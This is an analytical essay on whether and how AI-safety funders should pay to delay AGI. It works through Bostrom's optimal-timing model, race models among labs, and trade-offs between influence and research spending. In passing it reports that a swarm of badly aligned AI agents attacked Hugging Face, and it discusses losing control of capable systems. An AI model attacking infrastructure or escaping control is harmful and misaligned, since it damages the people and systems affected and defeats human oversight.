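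But governments had other reasons to race. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race" before the laboratory heads asked for slower progress. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", which had nothing to do with safety advocates.

The Week reports that technology shares fell after the September warnings. It also quotes an entrepreneur who called the warnings a sales pitch because Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to go public. The fall is some evidence against him, but we can't infer much about several years of investment from a few days of share prices.

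Even a small risk of backfiring can cancel a small expected delay. Suppose a campaign adds one percentage point to the chance of a law that would delay AGI by 12 months. This gives an expected delay of about 3.7 days. If the campaign also has a 2% chance of provoking a reaction that brings AGI forward by six months, the net expected delay is zero.

I think this risk was larger in 2015 than it is now. Back then, a warning could introduce a future founder or investor to the idea of AGI. In 2026, companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and they are unlikely to learn anything new about how valuable AGI could be from one more warning. The risk is probably still substantial for campaigns that describe AGI as a weapon that one country has to build before another.

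## What is a year of delay worth?

A year of delay gives people another year to prepare for AGI. It also postpones whatever good AGI would do, and some people will die in that time. Which matters more depends on how dangerous AGI would be without the delay, how quickly extra work makes it safer, and whose interests count.

### What the time could buy, and what it costs

According to The Indian Express, Amodei wants companies to use the time for alignment, testing, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and what he calls operational excellence. Companies could also use it to improve security. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If AI improved at half the speed, companies would have 12 to 24 months to prevent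 that.

He also wants the public to have time to decide how people should use AI. This kind of work is hard to speed up. A safety team can run more experiments with more chips, but elections come on fixed dates, and a new inspectorate learns mostly from experience.

The first harm of delay is that some people would die before AGI could save them. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). Nobody knows how many of them AGI could save. If it eventually prevented a fifth of all deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 12 million more deaths, because each year's reduction in deaths would come a year later. People would also stay ill or poor for longer.

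Another catastrophe could happen during the delay. Bostrom thinks the world may become more dangerous as AI approaches AGI, for instance because more people could make biological weapons. A long pause at that stage would leave everyone exposed to such weapons without the more advanced AI that might help defend against them.

A delay can also shift power to less careful developers. Besides the foreign rivals discussed above, Bostrom mentions armed forces. If a pause exempts national security, AI work may move from civilian companies to military programmes, which outsiders can't easily inspect.

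He thinks these side effects are smallest when the leading developer slows down voluntarily, because that requires no new agency and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it can also continue after it has served its purpose. He thinks this is more likely if a mass movement against AI wins the moratorium than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Funders of public campaigns should weigh that risk, although a delay that officials can easily end may also end too soon.

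### Surgery for a fatal illness

Bostrom's paper asks when humanity should launch superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count. He calls this the person-affecting perspective. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient, but the disease will do so anyway. (He doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence, because his argument works for either.)

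In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, launching immediately is better than never launching when:

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any x below 97%. Nearly all of that figure comes from the assumption that AI would end ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

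Few people want to choose between now and never, so Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. Let p₀ be the risk if the launch happens today, and suppose safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, at rate r. Average remaining life after a launch at time t is:

*E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁*

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second term counts the years they live afterwards, multiplied by the chance of surviving until the launch and the chance that it goes well. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one.

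From his solution, we can work out how low the risk should be before anyone launches:

*launch when the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)*

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. Risk takes 8.1 months to fall to that threshold from 20%, and 9.4 years from 50%. A starting risk of 5% is already below the threshold, so there is no reason to wait.

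The wait is short in the 20% case because the gain in safety barely exceeds the loss from deaths during the delay. A year of safety work lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, but 2.5% of people die during that year, most of whom would have lived to benefit. Average remaining life therefore rises only from 1,120 years to 1,120.6. If the risk starts at 50%, a year of delay raises average remaining life from 700 years to 752. Existing people's gain from a year of delay thus depends heavily on the initial risk.

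Bostrom adds three complications, one after another. These are the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* if safety work removes 10% of the risk a year:

| Assumptions | 20% risk at the start | 50% risk at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| People value each later year of life 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years |
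| Extra years also matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

He also notes that people who are old, ill or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving priority to the worst-off would therefore mean launching sooner.

The model's death rate of 2.5% is too high, which makes waiting look worse than it is. That rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people, more than three times the real number. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most of those deaths will come decades from now, when today's population is old. If we use a death rate of 0.8%, close to the real one, the threshold in the basic model falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and the best wait for a 20% risk rises from 8 months to almost 11 years. The best wait would be a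 little shorter in practice, because the death rate rises as people age. The correction matters less in the version where life after the launch is twice as good, raising the best wait from nothing to a little over two years.

### Why arrive quickly and then stop

So far, we have assumed that safety work progresses equally fast at every stage. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the system itself and use it as an assistant. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, the rate is 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% for another year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% after that.

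At these rates, the first 3.6 months with AGI remove 30% of the remaining risk, while the five years before it remove only 23%. If the risk today is 20%, it's best to pause for 9.4 months between building AGI and deploying it.

If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would do best to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. By our calculation from his rates, the risk at launch would be 10.5%, compared with 9.4% if AGI arrives on schedule and the pause lasts 9.4 months. Existing people would accept about one more percentage point of extinction risk to have superintelligence four and a half years sooner.

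Bostrom chose the rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured them. The plan also depends on somebody being able to pause once AGI exists. If competition prevents the pause, people who build AGI immediately launch at the full 20% risk, when delaying five years would have lowered it to 15.5%. Anyone who wants to hurry towards AGI on these grounds should therefore have good reason to expect the pause.

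The best length for a pause also depends on what researchers find. In another version, nobody knows the initial risk, and researchers test the system each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk. A law that fixes the length of a pause in advance doesn't allow it to change with the test results.

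### If future generations count

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If those people count as much as we do, the deaths of people alive today during a delay are still terrible, but they are a very small part of what is at stake. Bostrom leaves this perspective out of his models, but he cites his 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, which showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile in theory if they make extinction less likely.

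He also summarises a 2021 model by Binder, in which the main cost of waiting is that some other catastrophe might end humanity first. It is best to launch when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as that year's background risk would lower it. If the background risk is h a year, this happens when the risk from AI falls to h / (h + r). We can apply this to the case with a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly safety progress:

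| Who counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Launch when the risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% of them die | 18.6% | 8 months |
| People alive today, a realistic death rate | 0.8% of them die | 6.4% | 11 years |
| All future people | 1% chance of another extinction-level catastrophe | 8.7% | 8 years |
| All future people | 0.1% chance of another extinction-level catastrophe | 0.9% | 29 years |

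Safety work probably wouldn't keep removing 10% of the risk every year for 29 years, but a long wait could still be worthwhile if progress slowed. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and Bostrom's falling rates of progress after AGI, the best pause is about 33 years. For people alive today, Bostrom calculates a best pause of 1.3 years from the same rates.

Some people who care about the long-term future still prefer faster progress. *AI acceleration*, a commentary on an economics paper, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in 5 years exposes humanity to danger for less time than completing them in 20. Richer societies also spend more on safety, so growth may eventually lower the risk.

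This argument for speed works if the danger comes from the time between steps, but not if it comes from the steps themselves and rushing makes them worse. Suppose there are ten steps, which take 20 years on a slow route and 5 years on a fast one. Each year carries a 0.5% risk, and each step carries a 2% risk on the slow route and 4% on the fast one. The risk from the time between steps is then 9.5% on the slow route and 2.5% on the fast one, but the risk from the steps is 18% and 34%. The total risk is 26% on the slow route and 35% on the fast one. For AGI, the worry is mostly about losing control of a new and more capable system, which is a risk of the steps.

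### Who gains from a slower race?

Bostrom's calculations assume that one decision-maker sets the date. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model several companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the chance of "doom" but slows a company down, which makes it less likely to reach AGI first.

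With more companies in the industry, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. If the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect to be worse off if they build AGI.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose five companies have equal chances of winning. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every company 300, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. Even the winner expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60. A company that drops out still suffers if there is a catastrophe, so it expects −120. A company that stays in faces the same risk but has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it expects −108. All five therefore keep racing, although each would prefer that nobody built AGI.

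In such a race, the companies themselves gain if everyone slows down. According to an article on the paper (UChicago Harris, 2026), if one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could make such a commitment credible by letting outsiders see whether the company keeps it. The article also suggests that company leaders who call for industry-wide rules may be acting partly in their own interest. This makes their support more believable, but that support would probably weaken if the industry shrank to a few companies that expected to profit from AGI.

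The model also gives funders a reason not to treat all delay as good. In the model, giving each company fewer resources always makes AGI arrive later. It also makes AGI safer if the number of companies is above the critical number, but more dangerous if it is below, because companies with less to spend cut back on safety. Nobody knows which side of the critical number today's industry is on, so a compute cap could delay AGI and still raise the risk. A cap that sets aside some compute for safety, such as the AI Futures Project's 25% minimum, avoids part of this problem.

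### How much time is enough?

Amodei estimates that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because he thinks current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Mowshowitz says Amodei's position also assumes that operational excellence and moderate caution are enough. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't expect a year or two of following them to solve the problem.

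The AI Futures Project wants much more time. Lifland writes that getting the risk very low takes "many years of slowdown", because even with AI systems helping, researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The slowdown would be much longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks it probably requires an international agreement, such as the project's plan to delay superintelligence to 2040.

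These estimates differ partly because they have different goals. Amodei's year or two is meant to reduce the risk greatly, while Lifland wants to make it very small. We can see how much this matters by starting from a 20% risk and varying the speed of safety work:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk after one year | Risk after two years | Time to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 16% | 28 years |
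| 25% | 15% | 11% | 10 years |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 2% | 0.2% | 1.3 years |

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, two years would hardly count as a great reduction. If it cuts the risk by 50% a year, Amodei's claim is reasonable, but reaching 1% would still take more than four years. Amodei's and Lifland's positions are compatible if safety work is fast. If it is slow, a year or two achieves little, and only a delay as long as Lifland wants would be enough.

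The main disagreement is about the first column, and there is little evidence to settle it. Researchers can count the safety problems they have solved in current models, but they don't know how much of the danger from a much more capable model those problems represent.

### A month now or a month later?

At Bostrom's rates, a month of safety work just after AGI exists removes about 9.5% of the remaining risk. A month before AGI removes 0.4% to 0.9%, so the month after is worth 11 to 23 months before. Most of this advantage comes from the first months of a pause after AGI. Once that pause has lasted 3.6 months, another month is worth three to six months before AGI, and after 1.3 years it is worth no more than one. If companies would pause for a few months anyway, each month a funder adds is therefore worth much less than 11 to 23 months before AGI.

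Pausing too early can also waste time, as Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have done. Bostrom adds that if people decide an early pause was pointless, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers two points at which developers could stop: when they might no longer be able to control anything smarter, and when they have AI capable enough for people to hand work over to it. In one of its plans, the roadmap favours accepting some risk of losing control at earlier stages to leave more time for making the handover safe, unless methods of controlling AI stop working before then.

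That exception matters because developers may not notice that they have lost control until it's too late. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, not merely slow down, because nobody knows where the edge is. He finds Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, which adds up to only 12 weeks over six generations of models, absurdly short.

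By Bostrom's figures, if the risk is 20% when AGI arrives, the first 3.6 months of a late pause remove about 6 percentage points of it. If continuing to that stage adds more than 6 points of risk, developers would have done better to stop earlier, even if they learned nothing in the meantime.

Lifland has a further reason to pause AI research as soon as possible. He wants to show China that the US is serious and to gain time to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. In his plan, the early months of a pause are valuable mainly because they might lead to years of delay later, so it doesn't matter much that today's models are imperfect test subjects.

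A month of delay shortly before AGI is probably worth more than an earlier month to a developer or government that already has the power to stop development. Those without that power may need the earlier months to get it, because a law or treaty takes more than a few months to arrange.

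## How should a possible delay enter a spending model?

Cook and Corlouer suggested making the timelines depend on influence but never built that version of their model. We build a simple one below. The calculations are our own, and we invented every input that we don't credit to a source.

### When a later date helps

Suppose AGI will arrive on a known date. Let Q be the chance of success on that date, Q′ its yearly increase and d the discount rate. Moving the date back a little helps when:

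*Q′ / Q > d*

Delay is worthwhile only if the chance of success, Q, grows proportionally faster than the discount rate. For example, if Q is 50% and rises 4 points a year, a year's delay raises it to 54%. At a discount rate of 2%, success a year later counts for 98% as much, so the 54% is equivalent to a 52.9% chance without the delay, a gain of about 3 points. Delay would break even if Q rose by only 1 point a year.

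In Cook and Corlouer's "medium" case, where Q starts at 10%, delay helps if preparedness grows by more than 0.22 units a year. The threshold rises to 0.4 units at a Q of 50% and 2 units at 90%. A funder who spends $100 million a year on research adds about four units of research annually, before decay, so it can probably meet the threshold easily at first. But if the funder has already spent everything, its research and influence only decay, and delay makes success less likely. This result is partly due to the model ignoring everyone else's research, but it is also a reason to keep some money if a delay is likely.

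Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, derived the same condition, with the yearly risk of extinction from another cause in place of the discount rate. Gan (2026) also derived the condition in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and asked who would accept a one-month delay. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three companies that set a common speed would accept the delay if it raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.25% of its current value. A company racing the other two would require an 8.3% increase, 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and each month of delay lowers its chance of leading the market. As in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the companies would jointly gain from delays that none would accept alone.

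The condition can hold now and fail later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that an early launch is better when safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, and when it is very slow, because a long wait achieves little. The longest waits make sense when progress is between these extremes.

### Letting influence move the date

When timelines are uncertain, we can't just let this year's influence change this year's probability of AGI, as p(t, I(t)) does, because the probabilities across all years have to add up to one. If AGI becomes less likely in 2029, it has to become more likely in some other year. Influence can also keep affecting when AGI arrives after the influence itself has faded, because a year without AGI gives everyone another year to prepare.

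It is easier to start with h, the yearly rate at which AGI arrives if it hasn't arrived yet. Influence lowers h, and the timelines follow:

*p(t) = h(t, I) · exp(−∫ h(s, I) ds)*

The integral runs from today to t. The first factor is the chance that AGI arrives at t if it hasn't arrived before, and the second is the chance that it hasn't arrived before t. Lowering h in 2029 therefore makes AGI less likely to arrive in 2029 and more likely to arrive in every later year.

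For a small change in this year's odds, the gain is:

*gain = cut in this year's chance of AGI × (V − Q)*

Q is the chance of success if AGI arrives now. V is the average chance of success if it arrives later, after discounting.

Suppose AGI has about a 10% chance of arriving each year. Success has a 50% chance now, and the remaining 50% risk of failure shrinks by about 8% a year. That gives nearly 4 points in the first year and less each year after that. A funder wins a rule that halves this year's chance of AGI, from 10% to 5%:

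| Discount rate | Q | V | Gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 71% | 1.1 points |
| 0.5% | 50% | 68% | 0.9 points |
| 2% | 50% | 58% | 0.4 points |
| 5% | 50% | 45% | −0.3 points |

Cook's 90% confidence interval for the discount rate runs from 0.5% to 5%, so uncertainty about this input alone could change the result from a clear gain to a loss. A commenter on the forum version of Cook and Corlouer's post thought 2% was "way too high" for extinction risks other than AI, and Binder's example uses 0.1%. Cook's rate also covers smaller catastrophes that would make the funder's work useless. That justifies a higher figure, but I doubt it justifies 5%.

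The result in the last row is negative because the rule can delay AGI by much more than a year. If AGI fails to arrive this year, it takes another ten years on average, while safety progress slows and the discount keeps growing. A single year's delay would still be worthwhile at a discount rate of 5%, so a funder with a high discount rate should prefer restrictions that delay AGI by a fixed, short time.

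### Two possible dates

With only two possible dates, we can compare influence and research by hand. AGI arrives early with probability p and late otherwise. If E is the chance of success at the early date and L the chance at the late one, the overall chance is:

*U = p · E + (1 − p) · L*

Cutting p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (L − E). If success is no more likely at the late date than at the early one, delay has no value in this model.

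In this example, the chance of success is R / (R + 1,000), where R is the whole field's accumulated research. R is 1,000 at the early date, so E is 50%. p is also 50%, and there is no discounting. A donor has $10 million, which would add 10 to R at both dates if spent on research.

Suppose R doubles to 2,000 by the late date, so that L is 66.7%. The donor's research grant raises E by 0.25 points and L by 0.11 points, for an average of 0.18 points. Each one-point cut in p raises the chance of success by 0.167 points, so spending $10 million on influence matches research if it cuts p by 0.18 / 0.167, or about 1.1 points.

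| Growth of R between the dates | Success at the late date | Gain from $10 million of research | Cut in p that matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.4% | 0.24 points | 10 points |
| 50% | 60% | 0.20 points | 2 points |
| 100% | 66.7% | 0.18 points | 1.1 points |
| 200% | 75% | 0.16 points | 0.6 points |

The required cut varies 16-fold down the table, mostly because L − E changes. The starting value of p matters much less. If R doubles and AGI is 90% likely to be early, the required cut is 1.4 points instead of 1.1. Discounting matters more if the dates are far apart. With ten years between them and a 2% discount rate, the required cut is 3.7 points if R doubles, and delay does harm if R grows by only 10%.

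We can apply this to the grant from the first section, which spent $30 million to raise the chance of a 12-month delay from 20% to 25%. Here "early" means the rule fails, so p falls from 80% to 75%. For the grant to beat $30 million of research, R would have to grow by about 73% during the 12 months. If R grew by 10%, the grant would have to raise the rule's chances by about 30 percentage points instead of 5.

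R measures useful knowledge, not money or people. It could grow by 73% in a year, which sounds high for a research field, if AI systems do much of the safety research by then. But 10% growth may be optimistic if the hardest problems depend on a few people's ideas.

### One donor or the whole field

The $10 million donor can assume that R will keep growing because other people pay for that growth, but a funder who controls most of the field's money can't. If everyone switched from research to influence, R would stop growing and the delay would be worth nothing.

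Suppose the field has $1 billion to spend, and each $1 million spent on research adds 1 to R by the late date. (To keep things simple, none of it affects R at the early date.) Spending the whole billion on influence would cut p from 50% to 20%, with an effect that grows with the square root of the spending:

| Share spent on influence | p | Success at the late date | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
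| None | 50% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| A tenth | 41% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Half | 29% | 60% | 57.1% |
| All of it | 20% | 50% | 50% |

The best share to spend on influence is about a tenth. Spending half on influence is worse than spending none, even though it lowers p by 21 points.

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez recommended a much larger share in 2022. They wanted 40–60% of alignment researchers to work on "buying time", for instance by testing models for dangerous behaviour or explaining the risks to staff at AI companies. They estimated that about 20% were doing so. Their main argument was that a year's delay gives the whole field another year to work.

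They accepted that moving people out of research would slow it, but they wanted the best researchers to stay because they thought these might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If the top tenth do 90% of the useful work, the least productive half of the field could leave while R kept growing at nearly its old rate. Likewise, a funder who takes money from its weakest research projects slows R's growth less than assumed in the table, and can spend a larger share on influence.

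The multiplier can also mislead. Suppose 300 people work on safety and 30,000 on making AI more capable. Someone who cancels out one capabilities researcher's work for a year delays AGI by 1/30,000 of a year. That gives the 300 safety researchers a combined 1/100 of an average researcher-year. To do better than one safety researcher, an advocate has to slow more than 100 capabilities researchers as much as if each had stopped work for the year, which a law could do but persuading one engineer couldn't.

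### When to spend

Spending on influence can prevent AGI from arriving early only if it happens before the early date, and in practice well before. If AGI might arrive in four years, and a law takes two years to pass and one to enforce, money spent after the first year is too late.

Fading influence also favours spending soon, but only up to a point. At Cook's rate of decay, a relationship built one year before the early date has lost about a fifth of its strength by then, and one built four years before has lost nearly two thirds. The funder can't store influence for the 2040s, so it does best to use it on dates that are near enough. Rising prices also favour spending soon. In Cook and Corlouer's model, it is sometimes best to "wager" on short timelines by spending heavily now, even when AGI is expected around 2050. This happens when research can't replace influence and influence quickly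 fades or gets expensive. They wanted more work on this wager because the opportunity exists only now. A possible delay strengthens the case for it, because early influence could then change the date of AGI as well as the outcome.

Research money is different, because a likelier delay is a reason to save more of it. Suppose the $10 million donor can spend on research now or invest and have $20 million by the late date. Saved money is useless if AGI arrives early. With R doubling as before, the options compare like this:

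| Chance that AGI is early | Gain from research now | Gain from saving for the late date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 points | 0.11 points |
| 31% | 0.15 points | 0.15 points |
| 20% | 0.14 points | 0.18 points |

The donor should spend now if p is above about 31% and save if it is below. A law that cuts p from 50% to 20% would therefore change the best plan for every research donor, including those who had nothing to do with the law.

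The funder can wait for the result of a vote rather than guess it. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) found that replanning gains little if timelines change by less than 10 points. A campaign that adds one point to a law's chances changes timelines too little to affect anyone's schedule, but the law's passage could change them enough. It makes sense to keep some research money uncommitted until the vote.

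Uncertainty about which policy works is a reason to hold back some influence money too. Suppose a funder has two candidate policies, only one of which would slow AI, and will learn which within a year. Spending the whole budget on the right policy in one year would cut p by 2 points. Using Cook's diminishing returns, half the budget would still achieve 87% of that. There is a 20% chance that by next year it will be too late:

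- **Everything now, on a guess:** the expected cut is 1 point.
- **Everything next year:** it is 1.6 points.
- **Half now, half next year:** it is 0.87 + 1.39, or about 2.3 points.

Splitting the budget is clearly better than spending it all this year because returns diminish so steeply. Even if next year were certain to be too late, the funder would lose only 13% of this year's effect by holding back half. If a campaign needs some minimum amount to have any effect, 87% is far too high an estimate of what half the budget would achieve, and splitting could waste the money.

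### A longer fire alarm

Cook and Corlouer suggested an easier method, which keeps the timelines fixed but lets influence lengthen the fire alarm (the funder's advance warning of AGI). For instance, a funder might use its influence to persuade a company to hold back a finished system for longer.

Their equations already show how much this would matter. If a funder spends a sum m evenly over an alarm of length T, and work done earlier doesn't make new work cheaper, the research produced is:

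*T · (m / T)^η = m^η · T^(1−η)*

Cook guessed that η is 0.05 for research during an alarm. Doubling the money would then produce 3.5% more research, while doubling the time would produce 93% more. Extending a six-month alarm by one month would achieve as much as multiplying the budget by 19. With the ordinary η of 0.3, the extra month would still match a 43% larger budget. These comparisons don't depend on the unit of money, so they avoid the error that Trammell found.

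This supports their expectation that a variable alarm would shift spending towards influence. It also suggests that, if Cook's guess is right, saving cash for the alarm is a poor plan, because a large last-minute budget achieves little more than a small one. The funder should spend beforehand on things that would lengthen the alarm, such as an agreement between the leading companies not to overtake any company that stops.

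The value of those last months depends on what the AI is doing in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues thought that a year of research with AI assistants could be worth 5 to 10 times a year of research in 2022. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts a cost that they leave out, namely the danger of running a powerful system while researchers study it:

*value of a month = safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of waiting*

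Gan uses an example from the AI Futures Project in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe over the last 18 months before AI surpasses top experts. A one-month pause at the start of this period raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to about 28%. After 15.9 months, pausing increases the risk if safety research continues only at its usual rate, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the danger still lies ahead.

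A year-long pause with extra safety research works best at the very start, where it lowers the chance of catastrophe to 15%. The best time moves to the ninth month only if safety research becomes three times as productive over time and half of the early findings go out of date. Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats 75% as the upper end of a range and also tries 25%.

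A longer alarm period is much safer if the company can switch the system off or confine it between experiments. If the system keeps running throughout the company, the extra months could do more harm than good.

### Was the omission harmless?

Cook and Corlouer guessed that funders can't delay AGI enough to change their model's results much, especially if AGI arrives soon. We can test this by comparing the effect of a delay with the gain from the best spending schedule, which they report is generally 5–15% better than spending only the fund's investment returns. If the delay that influence buys raised U by 5%, leaving the delay out of the model would matter about as much as the smallest of those gains.

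Suppose AGI is due soon and has a 20% chance of success. A 5% improvement is then 1 percentage point. At a discount rate of 2%, the delay needed depends on how fast the chance of success is rising:

| Yearly rise in the chance of success | Net gain from a year's delay | Expected delay needed | Added chance of a 12-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.6 points | 20 months | not enough even if certain |
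| 2 points | 1.6 points | 7.5 months | 62 points |
| 5 points | 4.6 points | 2.6 months | 22 points |
| 10 points | 9.6 points | 1.3 months | 10 points |

In the second row, even guaranteeing that the 60-to-90-day waiting period passed wouldn't overturn their guess, because Lifland expects it to delay AI by at most five months. In the third row, the funder would have to raise the waiting period's chance of passing by 50 to 75 percentage points to overturn the guess. Much longer delays could overturn it more easily. In the second row, a treaty that delayed AGI by ten years would be enough if the funder raised the treaty's chances by about 8 percentage points.

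The answer also depends on what a month of delay costs. At $50 million per expected month, as in the illustrative grant, the 7.5 months in the second row cost $375 million, which the model's $4 billion fund could easily afford. At $500 million, the best rate we got from Kang's lobbying estimates, they cost $3.75 billion, or nearly the whole fund. Both figures are too low for a budget of that size, because each further month costs more than the last.

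I think their guess was reasonable for ordinary lobbying and short waiting periods. It is wrong if success is rising by 5 points a year or more near AGI and a funder can buy months for well under $500 million each, or if a funder can noticeably improve the odds of a treaty. They considered how hard it is to delay an early AGI, but not that a month of delay may be worth more if AGI comes early.

If AGI arrives later, funders have more time to win a restriction. Suppose they have a 50% chance of winning one before AGI arrives, and each year of delay raises that chance by 2 points. After discounting, a year's delay gains only 1 point, so a 5% improvement (2.5 points) takes 30 months of expected delay. AGI may be easier to delay if it is further off, but each month of delay would then do less good.

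None of this shows that a marginal grant should go to research, because the 5% test checks whether delay would change the value of the whole programme. A donor with $10 million should compare the next grant of each kind, as in the example with two dates. There, a cut of about one point can be enough.

### Influence without delay

Influence can also make AGI safer without changing its date, for instance by getting a company to use safety methods that already exist. In the model with two dates, the total gain from influence is:

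*gain = direct gain in success + cut in p × (L − E)*

If $10 million spent on influence directly raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points at both dates, then when R doubles, it needs to cut p by only about 0.5 points, rather than 1.1, to match research.

A funder who extends Cook and Corlouer's model so that p depends on influence has to avoid counting the same benefit twice. If part of influence's 40% weight in preparedness reflects a hope that policy will delay AGI, the funder should lower that weight.

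Some policies make AGI safer but also make it arrive sooner. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. In Gan's model, making every company spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. But the companies then race harder because the danger is lower, and by Gan's equations the last stretch of development takes about 16 months instead of 18.

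A funder who judged this policy only by its effect on delay would oppose it, even though it removes more than 20 points of risk. With two dates and R doubling, a policy that raises the chance of success by 1 point at both dates can raise p by as much as 6 points before it does net harm.

Safety research can bring AGI forward in the same way. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept their old speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Cook and Corlouer also mention that spending on AI safety might attract investment in capabilities, but they leave this out of their model.

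Binder describes a more worrying case. A government that fears a nuclear war, or mainly wants its own side to survive, may accept more risk from AI than would be best for humanity. Suppose it would launch a superintelligent system once the risk fell below 8.7%, while humanity would do better to wait until 0.9%. (These are the earlier thresholds for background risks of 1% and 0.1% a year.) If the risk is now 12%, the government waits about three years for it to fall far enough. If someone publishes a safety technique that cuts the risk to 8%, the government launches immediately. The launch is slightly safer than it would have been three years later, but other governments lose those three years in which to persuade it to keep waiting.

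A complete model would therefore let both research and influence spending change the timelines, so that p(t, I) becomes p(t, I, R). In the example with two dates, $10 million of research gains 0.18 points if R doubles. If that research also makes an early AGI 0.3 points more likely, the gain falls by 0.05 points, and influence spending has to cut p by only 0.8 points to match it.

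## How do funders weigh delay today?

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is probably the largest charitable funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical research, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the total for 2026 will probably exceed $1 billion, including $352 million committed in August.

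These sums don't include a figure for AI policy, and the post doesn't mention slowing AI. It describes a team that plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years. Like Cook and Corlouer's model, this approach treats the date as something to prepare for.

Coefficient Giving funds policy work. In 2025 it recommended $11.5 million over two years for a think tank that studies compute and international governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. Its call for AI governance proposals covered six subjects, according to Granted AI, a site that lists grants: technical governance, regulation, company policies, international cooperation, liability and strategic analysis. Slowing AI isn't on the list, though work on compute governance could lead to it, so slower AI looks like a possible side effect of the policy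 grants rather than a goal. Coefficient Giving has since created a separate team for US AI policy under Caleb Watney.

Cook and Corlouer recommend spending 5% to 35% of a fund each year, but we can't tell whether Coefficient Giving's $1 billion a year is in that range without knowing how much money is left. It is 5% if the donors have set aside $20 billion for AI, and a third if they have set aside $3 billion. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments have grown sixfold since 2024, so the percentage has probably risen unless new donors have enlarged the fund as quickly.

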